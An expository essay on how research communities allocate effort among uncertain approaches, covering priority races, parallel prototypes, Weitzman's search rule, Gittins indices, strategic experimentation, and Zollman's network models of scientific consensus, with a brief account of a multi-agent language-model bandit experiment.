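Fear of a rival also affects how carefully people work. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) models a scientist who can improve a project's quality by spending longer on it, but at a greater risk that someone else will finish first. More promising projects attract more rivals, so the model predicts that she will hurry most on the most important work. The archive can be used to test this because it records objective measures of quality, such as how precise the data are and how well a structure fits them. Structures that looked more promising in advance did attract more competition, and scientists finished them faster and to a lower standard.

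The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs gave them less reason to care about publication and priority. This suggests that competition caused at least part of it, though important proteins might also be harder to study. Hill and Stein estimate that bringing the low-quality structures deposited since the archive opened in 1971 up to standard would cost between 1.5 and 8.8 billion dollars.

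Some journals now offer scoop protection, a grace period in which they will still consider a paper after a rival has published the same result. *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help* provides some support for this with a simulation in which rewards for priority led scientists to use smaller samples over time, and larger rewards for coming second reduced the damage. In the running example, however, scoop protection would also weaken the incentive to leave the favorite. If everyone who found the answer got full credit, a researcher would have a 15.6 percent chance of credit on A, however many others worked there, and a 7.8 percent chance on B, so all ten would choose A.

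## Running several projects in parallel

The sponsor of a development program can pay for the first steps of several designs, look at the results, and finish only the best one. She doesn't have to rely on her initial estimate of the odds, as a planner who assigns everyone once and for all does. Around 1960, economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, worked out when starting several designs is worth the money.

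### Bad forecasts and cheap first steps

In *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development*, Marshall and Meckling (1962) compared the earliest and latest estimates of what 22 aircraft and missiles would cost to produce. On average, the latest estimate was 6.5 times the earliest. Adjusted for inflation and smaller orders, the average ratio was 3.2 or 2.4, depending on the method.

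The size of the underestimates varied widely, so a sponsor could not rely on the estimates to tell which design was cheapest. By the first method of adjustment, costs rose by a factor of 1.0 to 1.5 for cargo and tanker aircraft, and 1.1 to 14.7 for missiles. Marshall and Meckling caution that private projects may go differently, because the Air Force reimbursed military contractors for whatever they spent, which gave them a reason to understate costs.

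Early work on a design costs much less than finishing it. Klein (1962), in *The Decision Making Problem in Development*, reports that testing a preliminary model of a jet engine cost perhaps $5 million to $15 million, while serious problems could still appear after more than $150 million had gone into an engine. The preliminary test greatly improved forecasts of the engine's performance. After spending a third to a half of the money, developers could usually tell fairly clearly which engines would be good. At those prices, a sponsor could test four preliminary models for less than half the cost of finishing one engine.

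This reasoning fails if nobody can tell a good engine from a bad one until both are finished. Early tests would then be a waste, and the sponsor could protect herself only by paying for two complete engines. Klein thinks such cases are rare. In preliminary data on 22 weapon systems, cost estimates became more accurate at a roughly steady rate as development went on. In a comment printed with Klein's paper, Frederic Scherer pointed out that developers learn different things at different rates. Klein says that they usually work on reliability after solving the main technical problems, so a sponsor who drops designs early may know little about how reliable they would have been.

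### How many prototypes to build

*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) turned these observations into a model. Nelson favored parallel projects where the technical advance is large, nobody knows which alternative is best, and a prototype costs little compared with the whole system. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) examines in detail a numerical example from Nelson's better-known 1961 paper.

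The Air Force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million, and testing it takes 20 months. With probability 0.4 the design turns out to be good, and finishing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise it is poor, and finishing it takes $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force builds some prototypes side by side, then finishes one of them, choosing a good one if there is one. The table shows the resulting averages. The last column adds $1 million for each month of waiting.

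| Prototypes | Cost ($ million) | Time (months) | Cost including delay ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| 2 | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| 3 | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| 4 | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| 5 | 103.9 | 42.3 | 146.2 |

The second prototype is worth its $10 million cost even if delay costs nothing, because it lowers the chance of having only poor designs from 0.6 to 0.36, which saves $12 million on average. The third saves only $7.2 million this way, so it is worth building only because it also saves about four months. The fourth isn't worth building at this cost of delay.

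Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option of trying designs one after another. The Air Force could build one prototype, abandon it if it is poor, and build the next. With a limit of three prototypes, this costs $80.4 million on average and takes 65.7 months. That is $7.6 million cheaper than building two prototypes at once, but about 15 months slower, so it is better only if a month's delay costs less than about half a million dollars. Scherer adds that the true cost of delay is the benefit the finished product would have brought in the meantime. A sponsor should therefore run more projects at once when success is worth more.

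She can also work in rounds, starting a second batch only if the first one fails. Scherer calculates the most profitable plans when each trial has a 1 in 100 chance of success, roughly the odds in early tests of possible drugs. He assumes that a success brings in 25 times the cost of a trial every year. If all the trials have to run in the first year, the most profitable plan is to run 108, which gives a 0.66 chance of at least one success. With two rounds, the best plan allows for up to 174 trials and raises the chance to 0.83. The second round raises profits substantially, but a third or fourth adds little.

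In this calculation, the sponsor learns nothing about the remaining trials from the ones that fail. In earlier work, Scherer found that the case for running projects in sequence becomes stronger if each failure improves the next attempt. The case for running them in parallel becomes stronger if projects help one another while they are under way.

### What the best of several designs is worth

Nelson's designs are either good or poor. Suppose instead that their values are independent and follow a bell curve, and that a prototype reveals each value exactly. The best of two designs is then, on average, 0.56 standard deviations better than a single design. The best of four is 1.03 standard deviations better, and the best of eight 1.42. Doubling from four designs to eight therefore adds less than doubling from one to two.

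If the value of a design has a standard deviation of $100 million and a prototype costs $15 million, the sponsor should build four. The fourth adds about $18 million to the expected value of the best design, and a fifth would add only about $13 million. If the standard deviation is $200 million, she should build seven. Greater uncertainty justifies more projects because she can use a design that turns out unusually well and drop the ones that turn out badly.

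Inaccurate tests have the opposite effect. If test results have a correlation of only 0.5 with the designs' true values, all these gains are halved. With a standard deviation of $100 million, the sponsor should then build two prototypes instead of four. She could also test each design more than once, but she would then have to decide when to stop.

The value of research results also rarely follows a bell curve. Scherer cites studies in which the most profitable tenth of innovations earned between 48 and 93 percent of all profits in the sample. With an exponential distribution, which is moderately lopsided, the gains from choosing the best of two, four and eight designs are 0.50, 1.08 and 1.72 standard deviations. It is then worth running more designs, because the sponsor is looking for a rare result far better than the rest.

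### When to try the long shot first

A sponsor who can afford only one project at a time has to choose an order. Weitzman (1979) solved this problem in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* for projects whose outcomes are independent. He calls the searcher Pandora and the projects closed boxes. Opening a box costs a known amount and reveals the reward inside. When Pandora stops, she keeps only the best reward she has found.

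Weitzman gives each box a *reservation value* (his term is "reservation price"). This is the reward Pandora would need to have in hand already to be indifferent between stopping and opening that one box. If the box costs c to open and contains an uncertain reward x, its reservation value z satisfies, when delay costs nothing,

c = E[max(x − z, 0)].

The right-hand side is the average improvement on z that the box would bring. Pandora should open the boxes in descending order of reservation value and stop when her best reward so far exceeds the reservation value of every box still closed. Each reservation value depends only on its own box, so she can work out the plan without considering every possible sequence.

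For a project that yields R with probability p and nothing otherwise, the formula becomes

z = R − c/p.

Suppose two projects cost 20 each. The first has a 0.5 chance of yielding 100, and the second has a 0.1 chance of yielding 500. Each is worth 30 on average after costs, but the first has a reservation value of 60 and the second 300, so Pandora should try the long shot first.

If she starts with the safer project, she will always go on to pay for the long shot too, because even a reward of 100 is well below 300. If she starts with the long shot, she has a one in ten chance of succeeding and not having to pay for the safer project. Starting with the long shot is worth 57 on average, compared with 55 for starting with the safer project. Running both at once is also worth 55, so a sponsor who wants both results immediately gives up only 2 on average.

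Weitzman's own example has a similarly narrow margin. A company can develop two rival technologies, alpha and omega. Alpha is cheaper, quicker and more valuable on average, while omega usually fails but has a 20 percent chance of saving far more money. On its own, alpha is worth 55.5 and omega 19.7. But if the company can develop both in turn, starting with omega is worth 56.3 and starting with alpha 55.9. If there is time for only one, the company should choose alpha, so a short horizon can reverse the order. Weitzman notes that his rule no longer holds when Pandora may open only some of the boxes.

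Weitzman's argument for long shots depends on their having a larger prize. If every successful project is worth the same, as in the search for a cure for one disease, researchers following his rule begin with the project that has the highest chance of success per dollar. A project with a 0.3 chance of yielding 100 at a cost of 20 has a reservation value of only 33, so they should try it only after the project with the 0.5 chance has failed. The argument gives no priority to an approach that is both less likely to succeed and no better if it does, although Kitcher's reason for putting some people on it may still apply.

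The rule also ignores how bad the poor outcomes are, since Pandora can leave a disappointing reward in its box. Weitzman mentions in a footnote that the model can include a chance that opening a box causes an accident, which destroys all the rewards and ends the search. In the example with rewards of 100 and 500, Pandora should still open the long shot first unless its chance of causing such an accident is above about 23 percent.

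In Weitzman's model, Pandora also has to open a box before she can take what is in it. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) lets her take one box without looking inside, as a developer might adopt a design without testing it. This saves the cost of the test, but the design may turn out worse than expected. The best order for opening boxes and the best rule for when to stop can then both differ from Weitzman's.

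### Projects that fail together

Suppose ten projects each have a 0.1 chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.651.

Now suppose that all ten projects rest on one assumption, which has a 0.5 chance of being true, and that all of them fail if it is false. Each project succeeds with probability 0.2 if the assumption is true, so its overall chance is still 0.1. But the chance of at least one success falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or 0.446, and adding more projects that rest on the same assumption can't raise it above 0.5. If five projects rest on one such assumption and five on another, independent one, the chance is 0.559, which recovers more than half of the loss.

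If a sponsor already has ten projects that rest on one assumption, an eleventh adds only 1.07 percentage points to her chance of success. The eleventh matters only if the first ten fail, and ten failures would lower the probability that the assumption is true from 0.5 to about 0.1. The eleventh project's own chance of success would then be just under 0.02. An independent project with a 0.02 chance of success would add slightly more, 1.11 points, and one as good as the others, with a 0.1 chance, would add 5.5 points.

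The more doubtful a shared assumption is, the more it lowers the chance that at least one project succeeds. If the assumption had a 0.9 chance of being true and each project still had an overall chance of 0.1, at least one of ten projects would succeed with probability 0.623, close to the 0.651 for ten independent projects. A sponsor should therefore worry most about doubtful assumptions that many of her projects share.

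Weitzman left correlation out of his model because it makes the search problem much harder to solve. He thought it plausible that, other things equal, Pandora should first open a box whose contents are closely correlated with those of the others, since she would learn about them too. Similarly, a project that shares an assumption with nine others is a poor hedge, but it may be a good first test of that assumption if its result comes in before the others have to start.

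*The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) argues that competition makes researchers choose projects that are too similar. In its model, two teams choose from a range of projects, and the more similar their projects are, the more likely the teams are to succeed or fail together. Unusual projects cost more or, in a version where projects can only succeed or fail, have a lower chance of success. Society benefits only from the better of the two results, and the winner takes all or most of the reward. A team that chooses a project less like its rival's makes the rival more likely to succeed if the team fails, which benefits society but earns the team nothing.

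For example, suppose that two teams use the same standard method, which has a 0.4 chance of working. If it works, both succeed and each is equally likely to be first, so each has a 0.2 chance of the prize. One team considers an unrelated method with a 0.24 chance of working. Switching would lower its chance of the prize slightly, to 0.192, so it stays. But switching would have raised the chance that somebody solves the problem from 0.4 to 0.544. The rival's chance of the prize would have risen by slightly more than that, from 0.2 to 0.352.

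In Kitcher's model, scientists seeking a prize also leave the favored approach too rarely, but at most one approach can be right. Dasgupta and Maskin get a similar result when both teams can succeed. They say they had no settled view beforehand. They also acknowledge that the many cases of simultaneous discovery do not prove that scientists duplicate one another too much, since even a well-chosen portfolio would produce some simultaneous discoveries. Their results also depend on assumptions about costs. Without those assumptions, the model shows only that making the projects slightly less similar would help, and the best portfolio might look quite different.

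The same kind of competition can also encourage too much risk. Dasgupta and Maskin consider a firm whose rival will produce something with a quality between 4 and 5. The firm can choose a project with the same range or one with the same average but a range of 3 to 6. Choosing the wider range hurts the rival when the rival does well more than it helps the rival when the rival does badly. They find that in a large class of cases, competitors take more risk than is best for society. This part of the model assumes that projects are independent, so it does not show that a field will be both too risky and too uniform.

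### Five ways to make bomb material

The American atomic bomb program is probably the most famous research portfolio. According to Scherer, the authorities initially supported five methods of producing fissionable material, and in May 1942 they expected each to cost about $100 million. They carried four into production. They also developed two bomb designs, one using uranium and one using plutonium, and both worked.

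In December 1941 the favored methods for producing the material were gaseous diffusion and centrifugal separation. The centrifuge proved too difficult to develop, and the authorities canceled its production plant in November 1942. Gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation together produced the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. The ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943, so a sponsor who backed only the favorite would have chosen differently depending on when she decided.

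In Nelson's example, the Air Force finishes only one design, but the bomb program carried most of its methods through to production. Continuing with most of the methods makes sense if delay is very harmful and early tests leave a lot of doubt. DuPont's search for nylon was closer to the usual pattern of starting many projects and dropping most of them. In 1934 the company made 81 related compounds, and it took five into further experiments.

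*Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* lists three purposes for keeping several approaches going: to get better information for the eventual choice, to keep options open, and to protect against an unsatisfactory result. Parallel work in the bomb program served all three purposes, but one success isn't enough to tell how many methods the program needed. Scherer says there is no systematic evidence on how widely sponsors use parallel projects. Most of his examples ended well, so they give little idea of how often sponsors paid for a second or third project and got nothing from it.

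## How long to keep testing an uncertain approach

Weitzman's Pandora pays once to investigate a project and learns everything about it. In a bandit problem, one result may be luck, so a decision maker may have to try an approach, or "arm", several times before she knows what it is worth. In each round she picks one arm and learns only its payoff.

### What one test costs

Suppose a known approach yields 0.6 in every round. An untried one has a 0.2 chance of yielding 1 in every round, and otherwise it always yields nothing. A decision maker who tests it for one round can expect 0.2 instead of 0.6 in that round, a loss of 0.4. In each later round she gains 0.08 on average, because there is a 0.2 chance that the test succeeded and she now gets 1 instead of 0.6. It takes five later rounds to make up the loss, so the test is worthwhile only if more than six rounds remain, including the test itself.

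The test gains her an average of 1.12 with 20 rounds left and 7.52 with 100. If she tests at all, she should do it now, because waiting leaves fewer rounds in which to use the answer. Even when testing is the right choice, she will find four times out of five that the new approach is worthless.

She may not know how many rounds are left. If there is a one in ten chance after each round that the work ends, a payoff in the next round counts 0.9 times as much as one now, a payoff in the round after that 0.81 times as much, and so on. The multiplier 0.9 is the *discount factor*. *Lecture 5* (Goodman 2009), notes from a Stanford course, gives the rule of thumb that planning for T rounds corresponds to a discount factor of about 1 − 1/T, so 0.9 corresponds to ten rounds and 0.99 to a hundred. In the example, the test is worth making if the discount factor exceeds 5/6, which again corresponds to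 six rounds.

### The Gittins index

A single test rarely shows whether an approach is worth continuing, and planning for every possible series of results soon becomes unmanageable. If each of n options, or "arms", can be in m states, a planner has to consider mⁿ combinations (Chakravorty and Mahajan, 2014, *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation*). In 1974 John Gittins and D. M. Jones found a way to examine each arm separately. They gave each arm a number, now called its Gittins index, and showed that under certain conditions the best plan is always to play the arm with the highest index.

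The index is the sure payoff per round that would make the decision maker indifferent between taking it for good and trying the uncertain arm, with the right to stop whenever she likes. One can also calculate it as

index = (expected discounted payoff until stopping) / (expected discounted number of rounds until stopping),

using whichever stopping rule makes the ratio largest. In the example, she should stop after one round if the untried approach pays nothing and otherwise never stop. With a discount factor of 0.9, an endless run of rounds counts as ten. The expected payoff is therefore 0.2 × 10, or 2, and the expected number of rounds is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1, or 2.8. The index is 2/2.8, or 0.71, which is above 0.6, so she should try the new approach. With a discount factor of 0.75 the index is only 0.5, and she should leave it alone.

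The calculation takes longer when each trial can succeed or fail by luck. Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, does it by working backwards. Let a and b count the successes and failures so far, including any that stand for the prior belief, and let m = a/(a + b) be the estimated chance of success. The advantage of the uncertain arm over a sure payoff of λ is then

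V(a, b) = max{0, m − λ + d · [m · V(a + 1, b) + (1 − m) · V(a, b + 1)]},

where d is the discount factor. The index is the smallest λ for which V is zero.

If the decision maker knows nothing about an approach, every chance of success between 0 and 1 seems equally likely to her. She represents this *uniform prior* by setting a and b to 1. Her estimate is then 0.5, but the index is higher. *Gittens Index* (2019), a glossary entry from Statistics.com, reproduces the index value from Gittins's 1979 paper for a discount factor of 0.75, and *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015) gives the value for 0.99. The value for 0.9 comes from solving Edwards's equation.

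| Discount factor | Approximate horizon (rounds) | Index | Bonus over the estimate of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.87 | 0.37 |

The bonus is the value of what the researcher may learn, and it shrinks as trials accumulate. With a discount factor of 0.99, the index falls from 0.87 to 0.70 after one failure and to 0.57 after two. If the alternative is a known approach that succeeds 60 percent of the time, she should try the new one and drop it if the first two trials fail.

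Because of the bonus, an approach with a worse record can be the better one to try next. Starting from a uniform prior, a treatment that has worked in one of three patients has an estimated success rate of 0.4, and one that has worked in five of ten has a rate of 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.99, their indices are 0.673 and 0.650, so the next patient should get the first treatment. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* also gives a version of the index for trials with a fixed number of patients. The less-tested treatment still has the higher index with 80 patients left, but with 40 left its index is slightly lower, at 0.6067 against 0.6075. There is no bonus for the last patient, so the doctor should choose the treatment with the higher estimated success rate.

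*Some results on the Gittins index for a normal reward process* shows that greater uncertainty never lowers the index when payoffs follow a bell curve. Goodman gives an example where ignoring uncertainty would be a serious mistake. One arm is known to succeed half the time, and many others have an estimated success rate of only a third, based on almost no data. Anyone who always chooses the arm with the highest estimate will never try the others. Yet under the prior in Goodman's example, each has a one in four chance of being better than the known arm. With ten of them, the chance that at least one is better is 94 percent.

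### Where the index rule breaks down

Choosing the approach with the highest index is optimal because an approach doesn't change while nobody works on it. Suppose a plan begins with a stretch of work that yields an average reward of 0.5 per round, followed by a stretch on another approach that yields 0.7. Swapping them brings the larger rewards forward, when they count for more, and loses nothing because the postponed approach stays the same. A swap like this can improve any plan that doesn't start with the highest-index approach.

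Chakravorty and Mahajan list the conditions. The decision maker plays one arm at a time, the other arms stay frozen, and her payoff depends only on the current state of the arm she plays. Research often violates them:

- *Switching costs.* New equipment and training make the payoff depend on what the researcher did last. If each move between approaches in the opening example cost 0.3, the test would be worth making only with at least 13 rounds left, instead of seven.
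- *Related approaches.* If two approaches share an assumption, neither is frozen while the other is in use, and the index of each leaves out what it would show about the other.
- *Outside progress.* A method that needs fast computers may improve while nobody is working on it.
- *A fixed deadline.* The exchange argument needs an endless horizon in which each round counts for a constant fraction of the one before. Lattimore (2015), in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives an example with a deadline in which the index rule makes the wrong choice.

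The last violation may matter little. In Lattimore's tests with two arms and short horizons, the index rule and the optimal plan behaved almost identically. Related approaches probably matter more for research, since rival approaches to the same problem often have a lot in common.

### When only the final choice counts

The index maximizes total payoff. This suits a doctor who cares equally about the patients in a trial and later patients, but not a team that has to adopt one design by a deadline and doesn't mind how badly the prototypes do before then. Statisticians call the team's problem *best-arm identification*.

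In the opening example, whether to test depends heavily on the goal. If only the approach adopted at the deadline counts, the loss of 0.4 during the test doesn't count. One spare round before the deadline is then enough to justify the test, because testing raises the expected payoff of the adopted approach from 0.6 to 0.68.

Now a trial matters only if it could change the final choice. The team should therefore run few trials of clearly bad approaches, and it has no reason to keep using a clear leader for its payoffs. Most trials should go to the leader and its closest rivals, to find out which is best. *Successive halving* is a simple way to do this. The team divides its trials equally among several stages, tests all the remaining approaches equally in each stage, and drops the worse half before the next.

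For example, a team with eight approaches and 96 trials could test each approach 12 times. With successive halving, it would test each approach four times, then the best four another eight times each, and then the best two another 16 times each. Suppose one approach succeeds in 70 percent of trials, one in 50 percent, and the other six in 10 percent. Equal testing finds the best approach about 84 percent of the time. Successive halving finds it nearly 88 percent of the time, even if the team ignores the results of earlier stages. If the seven inferior approaches all succeeded in 30 percent of trials, the two methods would do equally well, at about 90 percent, because no approach would be easy to rule out early. Halving also assumes that the first four trials are a fair sample. It would probably drop an approach that works only after years of development in the first round.

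Some research needs only one success that everyone will recognize, such as finding the structure of a molecule. A success ends the search, so only failures can guide later attempts, and each failure makes an approach look worse. If the approaches are independent and every attempt takes the same resources, researchers should always try the approach with the best odds next, as in Weitzman's problem when all successes are worth the same. Uncertainty about an approach is no extra reason to try it. Suppose an untried approach with a uniform prior competes with one that succeeds 40 percent of the time. Researchers who need one success should try the new approach first, because its chance of success is 50 percent, and leave it after one failure, because its chance then falls to a third. Someone maximizing total payoff with a discount factor of 0.99 would leave it only after four failures in a row.

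The large bonuses in the table are therefore not justified for research that needs only one success. If researchers can recognize a success, they should pursue the approach that currently has the best odds. If they have to commit to an approach before they can see whether it works, as AI developers may have to, best-arm identification is the better model. It can justify a lot of testing, but only of approaches that still have a chance of being chosen.

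### Waiting for someone else to run the test

When several laboratories can see one another's results, each has a reason to let the others do the testing. Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005) find in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* that this free-riding leads to too little experimentation.

In the model, each laboratory divides its time between a safe approach, which yields s per unit of time, and a risky one, which is either good for all of them or bad for all of them. A bad approach yields nothing, while a good one produces breakthroughs at random moments and yields an average of g per unit of time, which is more than s. All the laboratories see all the results, so they share a belief p that the risky approach is good. That belief falls while they test the approach without a breakthrough, and the first breakthrough raises it to 1.

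If N laboratories cooperate, they should all work on the risky approach until p falls to

p(N) = μs / [(μ + N)(g − s) + μs],

and then all give up. Here μ is the discount rate divided by the rate at which one laboratory produces breakthroughs on a good approach. As N rises, p(N) falls, because each result benefits more laboratories. When the laboratories act separately, Keller and colleagues find only one equilibrium in which all of them behave alike. In it, testing stops at p(1), the belief at which a laboratory with no colleagues would give up.

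With s = 0.6, g = 1 and μ = 1, a laboratory that ignored the future would stop testing once p fell below 0.6. A laboratory that planned ahead but worked alone would continue until p reached 0.43, as would ten laboratories acting separately. Ten cooperating laboratories would continue until p reached 0.12. If p starts at 0.5, the cooperating laboratories will do about seven times as much testing as the separate ones. If the approach is good, they will abandon it 14 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the separate laboratories.

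This happens because a laboratory bears the full cost of its testing but shares the benefit with the others. When p is near 0.12, a little more testing brings each of the ten laboratories a benefit equal to about a tenth of the cost, so the group breaks even but the laboratory doing the testing recovers only about a tenth of that cost. Adding laboratories doesn't help, because total testing in this equilibrium is the same for any number of laboratories.

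The laboratories also test slowly, because each puts only part of its time into the risky approach as confidence in it falls. Keller and colleagues find that they do better by taking turns, and better still when they share the burdensome later tests more evenly. Renault, Solan and Vieille (2025) note in *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* that laboratories can overcome free-riding if they respond to one another's past conduct as well as to the current belief about whether the approach works. The inefficiency therefore arises partly because the laboratories lack agreements that people who know each other could make.

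Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris analyzed an earlier version of this problem in 1999. In their model, both good and bad news arrive continuously through noisy payoffs. They also found free-riding, but it was partly offset by what they called the encouragement effect. A laboratory may keep testing when its confidence is so low that it would have stopped if alone, because a good result could persuade others to join in, and it would then learn from their work. Keller and colleagues find no such effect, because in their model the first breakthrough settles whether the approach is good and leaves the pioneer nothing to learn from others. The effect returns in Keller and Rady's *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* (2010), where the risky approach pays off at either a high or a low rate, so one success no longer settles the question. Most research results leave some doubt, so the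 models with an encouragement effect are probably closer to actual research.

Laboratories with a good established program have less reason to take risks. Das, Klein and Schmid (2024) give two players different safe payoffs and find that, if the payoffs differ enough, there is an equilibrium in which the player with the higher safe payoff experiments less. They suggest this helps explain why innovations often come from startups rather than market leaders.

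Hiding results can lead to too much testing instead of too little. In a model by Renault and colleagues, two players see each other's choices but not each other's payoffs. If one persists with the risky approach, the other may suspect a success and become more willing to test it too. Each therefore has a reason to keep testing after a failure, to encourage the other to test. In equilibria where the players don't randomize, they do at least the socially optimal amount of testing and at most twice as much. Network models give a reason for sharing less that doesn't depend on free-riding.

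### An experiment with language-model agents

In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of a small language model, qwen2.5:7b, play a bandit game for 20 rounds. In each round an agent could take a safe reward of 10 or give up 8 to pull an unknown arm, which always yielded 24, whichever agent pulled it. All the agents were told the best reward anyone had found so far, so one agent's exploration could inform the whole group.

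The experimenters varied how many of its peers each agent could observe. When agents could observe no one, the group's discounted payoff averaged 1,823. When all agents could see each other's past choices, it averaged 2,031. The group would have earned about 1,283 if all ten agents had always taken the safe reward, and about 2,053 if all had pulled the unknown arm from the start. Full observation thus raised the group's share of the possible gain over the safe reward from 70 percent to 97 percent.

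The agents saw only one another's actions through the links and already knew the best reward, so they seem to have gained by imitation. Ilami and Heydari did find that agents tended to move toward the choices of the peers they observed. In a separate game, where agents could contribute tokens to a common pool or keep them, full observation lowered the group's payoff from 9,299 to 5,514 because low contributions spread.

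The bandit game is a weak test of the free-riding models, although exploration in it is a public good. An agent that pulled the unknown arm earned 16 after costs, more than the safe reward, so exploring first required no sacrifice, though the agents didn't know this beforehand. Ilami and Heydari themselves classify the game as one in which individual and collective interests broadly agree, and they used only one model. A stronger test would use an unknown arm that usually pays less than the safe one, so that an agent could gain by letting others try it first.

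## When sharing results makes a community settle too early

Free-riding laboratories test too little because each hopes to learn from the others. A community can also give up on the better approach when nobody free-rides and everybody reports their results honestly. Zollman showed this in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), using a 1998 model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal.

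### Testing in a network

A group of agents faces a bandit problem with two arms, which we can think of as an old treatment and a new one. The old treatment works half the time, and everybody knows this. The new one works with probability 0.501, but the agents know only that its success rate is either 0.501 or 0.499. Each agent starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the new treatment is the better one. The agents then repeat four steps:

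1. Each agent picks the treatment she currently thinks is better.
2. She gives it to 1,000 patients and counts the successes.
3. She sees her own results and those of the agents connected to her.
4. She revises her belief by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

A run ends when every agent uses the old treatment, or when every agent is more than 99.99 percent sure that the new one is better. The agents never try a treatment just to learn about it, so they ignore the bonus for uncertainty in the Gittins index.

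If an agent sees k successes in n trials of the new treatment, Bayes's rule multiplies her odds that it is better by

(0.501/0.499)^(2k − n).

A batch with 480 successes in 1,000 trials multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 0.85. An agent who began with a probability of 0.52 that it is better drops to 0.48 and goes back to the old treatment. About one batch in ten is at least this bad, and 46 percent of batches have fewer than 500 successes, even though the new treatment is better. Agents learn nothing from trials of the old treatment, because they already know how often it works.

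Zollman compared three networks. In the *cycle*, the agents form a ring and each sees only the results of her two neighbors. The *wheel* is a cycle in which one agent is also connected to all the others. In the *complete* network, every agent sees everyone's results.

### How an unlucky run ends the testing

Zollman gives an example with four medical researchers, who put the chance that a new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. The two who favor the new treatment test it. It is better, but both get a mildly unfavorable result, which has probability 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. Once all four have seen both results, their beliefs fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Nobody tests the new treatment again, so nobody can discover the mistake. This happens 16 percent of the time. If the most confident researcher hadn't seen her colleague's result, her belief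 would have fallen only to 0.56 and she would have run another test.

Suppose the four continue for as long as anybody favors the new treatment, and a favorable result counts for as much as an unfavorable one. With full sharing, the chance that they eventually abandon the better treatment is 4/9, or 44 percent. If each researcher saw only her own results, the chance that both researchers testing the treatment would eventually give up is 8/27, or 30 percent. But the other two would never hear about the new treatment's successes. A sparse network is a compromise because it delays the spread of unlucky results but still lets good results reach everyone.

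One can also estimate how often a complete network fails. Everybody in it has the same evidence, so testing stops only when that evidence leads even the agent who was initially most confident in the better treatment to abandon it. If her initial belief was b, and b is above one half, the chance of this ever happening is at most (1 − b)/b, and close to that when each round brings only weak evidence. Averaging over random starting beliefs gives a failure rate of about 1/(N − 1) for N agents, except in very small groups. Ten agents would abandon the better treatment about 11 percent of the time, and a hundred about 1 percent of the time. A cycle is less likely to fail because the evidence has to be misleading in every neighborhood separately.

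### Reliability against speed

Bala and Goyal studied an infinite line of agents who each see only their two neighbors' results. Under mild assumptions about the agents' starting beliefs, such a community always finds the better action. It may fail if everyone can also see the results of a "royal family", because a run of bad luck in the royal family misleads everyone at once.

Zollman's wheel is a finite version of this. In 10,000 simulated runs for each network and group size, groups connected in a cycle found the better treatment more often than groups connected in a wheel, and groups in a complete network found it least often. Nobody in the complete network was more prominent than anyone else, so the number of connections seems to matter more than the presence of a central figure. Zollman checked this by simulating every possible network of three to six agents. In groups of six, the best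 predictor of success was density, the share of possible connections that exist, and lower density was better. How unequally the connections were distributed made no difference.

The denser networks succeeded much faster. Among groups of six, reliability varied by less than ten percentage points across networks, while the average time to success varied more than threefold. In four of the five most reliable networks, removing any one connection would have split the group in two. The five fastest networks had all or nearly all possible connections.

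Zollman also compared how agents in the complete network of six and in the most reliable one responded to bad results. When the new treatment did worse than expected, about four times as many agents changed treatment in the complete network. When only one agent was still using the new treatment, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody using it in the next round.

All of this assumes that the new treatment is better. When the old one is better, the scientists in every network end up using it, because anyone who keeps testing the new treatment keeps getting evidence against it. Sparse communication then only prolongs the use of an inferior treatment. Whether a community should accept the delay therefore depends partly on how often its new ideas are improvements.

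### Ulcers and stubborn researchers

In 2010 Zollman applied the model to the history of peptic ulcers. Researchers had suspected both bacteria and excess acid of causing ulcers since the late nineteenth century. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Palmer examined stomach tissue from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria, and concluded that earlier sightings were contamination. Most researchers then dropped the bacterial theory until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it around 1980. They later shared a Nobel Prize for showing that a bacterium causes most ulcers. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) suggests that if fewer researchers had known of Palmer's study, some might have kept looking for bacteria and confirmed the theory sooner.

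The case fits the model in that a single persuasive result stopped nearly all the work that could have corrected it. But the source of the error fits badly. Palmer used a stain that shows this bacterium poorly, so his error was systematic, whereas Zollman's agents are misled only by chance. Ten isolated laboratories using Palmer's stain would all have missed the bacterium, so the field needed a variety of methods as well as some researchers who were unaware of his result.

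In the 2010 model, Zollman also let agents hold a wider range of beliefs, instead of having them choose between two candidate success rates. Each agent starts with imaginary counts of past successes and failures, as in the calculation of the Gittins index, and adds real results to them. The larger the initial counts, the more stubborn she is. Suppose she starts with three successes and one failure, an estimate of 0.75, and then sees a batch with 480 successes in 1,000. Her estimate drops to 0.48. If she had started with 3,000 successes and 1,000 failures, it would drop only to 0.70.

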